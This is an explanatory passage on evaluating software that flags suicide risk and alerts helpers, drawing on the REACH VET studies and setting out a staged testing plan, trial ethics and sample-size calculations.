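In *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (2021), McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues found that the share of flagged patients with a recorded suicide attempt was 10 percentage points lower in the six months after the flag than in the six months before. But when they ran the software on records from before the programme existed, the share also fell, by 7 points, among the patients it would have flagged, although no flag had prompted anyone to contact them. Such software tends to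 flag people at their worst, and many then improve anyway, an effect called *regression to the mean*.

McCarthy and colleagues estimated the programme's effect at 2 points after also allowing for changes among patients just below the threshold, or 5 points when they adjusted for age and sex as well. Such a simple adjustment should not normally more than double the estimate, so the size of any benefit is uncertain. The study did not randomise patients, and other differences between the two periods may remain.

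Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed patients for up to two years and found no association between the programme and deaths from suicide or any other cause. According to *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET*, the programme's model misses 98.1% of suicide deaths, largely because it flags so few people. This may partly explain the result, since even perfect outreach to the flagged patients would barely change the total number of suicides.

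The programme has flagged more than 130,000 veterans since 2017. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that a new funding law encourages more predictive modelling. A better model would find more veterans in danger, but someone would still have to show that contacting them helps.

### Why rescue stories can't replace a comparison group

Without the earlier patients as a comparison, the department could have credited REACH VET with the whole 10-point fall. Operators make the same mistake when they treat rescue stories as evidence that sending someone helps, because most people they contact would have survived anyway.

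If a clinic offered Simon's skills course to 1,000 similar patients, about 961 would have no recorded self-harm over the next 18 months, compared with about 969 under usual care. Some of the 961 might sincerely say that the course saved them, even if it made matters worse overall. Without a comparison group, the clinic could mistake their gratitude for evidence that the course worked. Yang and colleagues report that Tree Hole prevented 3,629 suicides, but that figure has no comparison group either.

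Comparing people who accepted help with people who didn't isn't a reliable way to test whether help works. In Simon's trial, people who refused a programme altogether did best, followed by those who stayed with it for more than three months, and then those who dropped out. Comparing only the last two groups would make the programme look beneficial.

Individual cases can reveal faults, such as an alert that went to a violent former partner. They can also show without a trial that a visit helped, as when a friend finds someone unconscious and calls an ambulance in time. But a few such cases can't show whether the system does more good than harm.

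### A test in four stages

An operator should first test whether the system's inferences are accurate, which costs less than testing visits, and send helpers only once the inferences are good enough to justify the risk of a visit. It should set numerical limits for stopping before each stage begins.

| Stage | What happens | What to measure | Reasons to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare with self-reports | Volunteers report their feelings while the software makes its own estimates | Sensitivity, specificity and differences between groups of people | The software does no better than one simple question, or fails badly for one group |
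| 2. Run silently | The system monitors consenting users but alerts no helper | False alarms, missed cases, reviewers' delays, and whether people write less | Too few alarms are real to justify the planned response |
| 3. Pilot with pairs | A watched person and a chosen friend both agree to real alerts | Whether help arrives, whether it was welcome, and harm to either person | A serious injury, an alert to the wrong person, or more distress than the agreed limit |
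| 4. Randomise | Chance decides whose alerts reach a helper | Self-harm, deaths, distress and all the harms from stage 3 | Clear evidence of more harm among people whose helpers get alerts |

In stage 1, the developer should test only people whose data it didn't use for training, as with wearable sensors. The volunteers shouldn't see the software's estimate before answering, or it may influence what they say. Some volunteers should also have a confidential interview with a clinician, since people in danger may hide it.

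Stage 2 has to include people the system never flagged. In the imaginary school, the software flagged 60 of 1,000 pupils, 15 of them correctly. If a clinician interviews a random fifth of the other 940 and finds one pupil in serious distress, the best estimate is that the software missed five, which gives a sensitivity of 75%. But with only one case found, the true number missed could plausibly be anywhere from one to about 25. Sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 38% to 94%, so a single school is too small to settle the question.

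The operator should follow up with both members of each pair, for example after a week and again after three months. Helpers can report lost sleep, injuries, distress, time spent and whether they want to continue. People who were wrongly flagged can say whether the alert embarrassed them, revealed a secret, damaged the friendship or made them stop confiding in anyone. The operator should ask the same questions of pairs who had no alert, because friendships also go wrong without one.

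Recruiting pairs will be hard. *Effects of Community-Based Caring Contact in Reducing Thwarted Belongingness* describes a trial of volunteer support after self-harm that recruited only 40 people from four Hong Kong emergency departments. A small pilot also cannot establish safety. If none of 100 pairs has a serious injury, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

### Randomising without abandoning anyone

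In stage 4, the operator should randomise people, not single alerts. Otherwise a friend who visits after Monday's alert may also call on Thursday, when the system was supposed to leave her out. The analysis should compare people by their assigned group, whether or not a helper went.

Simon's team assigned patients to outreach or usual care without asking them first, because a trial limited to people who wanted outreach would reveal little about offering it to everyone. *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* (Simon, Beck and colleagues, 2016) describes long discussions with ethics boards before the team got permission. An operator that reads private messages should ask for consent at the start. The results will then apply only to people who sign up, which is enough for an opt-in service because it covers no one else.

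People in evident danger must get help in every group. A clinician on duty should read each alert before learning which group the person is in. If the message mentions an overdose, or a plan and the means to carry it out, the clinician arranges emergency help at once. The same rule applies in the silent stage, so clinicians may act on some alerts then too. Only the less certain alerts enter the randomised comparison. The trial therefore can't measure the effect of responding to obvious emergencies, but the need to respond to them isn't in dispute.

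The comparison group should still get whatever it would get without the trial, such as a helpline number and a suggestion to call a friend. The American Foundation for Suicide Prevention's *Effectiveness of Two Way Caring Texts vs One Way Caring Texts* describes an Idaho trial in which patients who don't get caring texts still get their usual care, a list of resources and encouragement to call the national crisis line. Everyone must also know that nobody may come after an alert, so that no one waits for a friend who hasn't been told.

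The main outcome should be self-harm that leads to hospital treatment or death, taken from records that cover both groups equally. A count of all recorded self-harm could be misleading, because a friend who takes someone to hospital adds an episode that might otherwise have gone unrecorded. People's own ratings of distress, loneliness and trust should be secondary outcomes.

An independent board should check regularly for harm. Simon and colleagues planned such checks three times a year. They didn't try to judge whether the outreach had caused any individual suicide attempt, because a single case couldn't show that. A dispatch trial also needs a faster procedure for harms whose cause is clear. If police injure someone after an alert, or a helper crashes on the way, the operator should pause the trial while the board investigates.

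### How many people a trial needs

For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people with the outcome in the two groups. The 1.96 limits the trial to a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives it an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, which is called the trial's *power*. The terms in square brackets measure how much the results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

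To detect a rise in survival after cardiac arrest from 14% to 17%:

n = 7.84 × (0.1204 + 0.1411) / 0.03² ≈ 2,280 per group

HeartRunner, with 2,060 patients in both groups together, was less than half that size. To detect a fall in self-harm from 3.1% to 2.5%:

n = 7.84 × (0.0300 + 0.0244) / 0.006² ≈ 11,850 per group

Simon's trial had just over 6,200 people per group. Its planners aimed to detect a larger fall (25%) from a higher starting rate (3.8%).

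Low participation means a trial needs many more people. Suppose outreach lowers the rate from 3.1% to 2.5% only among the 31% who take part, and they start with the same risk as everyone else. The rate for the whole group then falls only to about 2.9%, and the trial needs about 132,000 people per group. False alarms also reduce the average effect, since a visit can't prevent self-harm in someone who was never going to attempt it. This is a practical reason to improve the inferences before testing the visits.

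Deaths are even rarer. Dent and colleagues estimate that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference in suicides over a year.

A single university or start-up can't run a trial of that size, so operators would have to pool their data or measure an outcome that everyone has, such as a score for suicidal thoughts. Detecting a difference of d standard deviations takes 2 × 7.84 / d² people per group. Homan and colleagues found an average difference of 0.2 standard deviations in such scores, which would take about 390 people per group to detect. A trial that small could show that people feel less suicidal after a helper's visit, but not that fewer of them go on to harm themselves.
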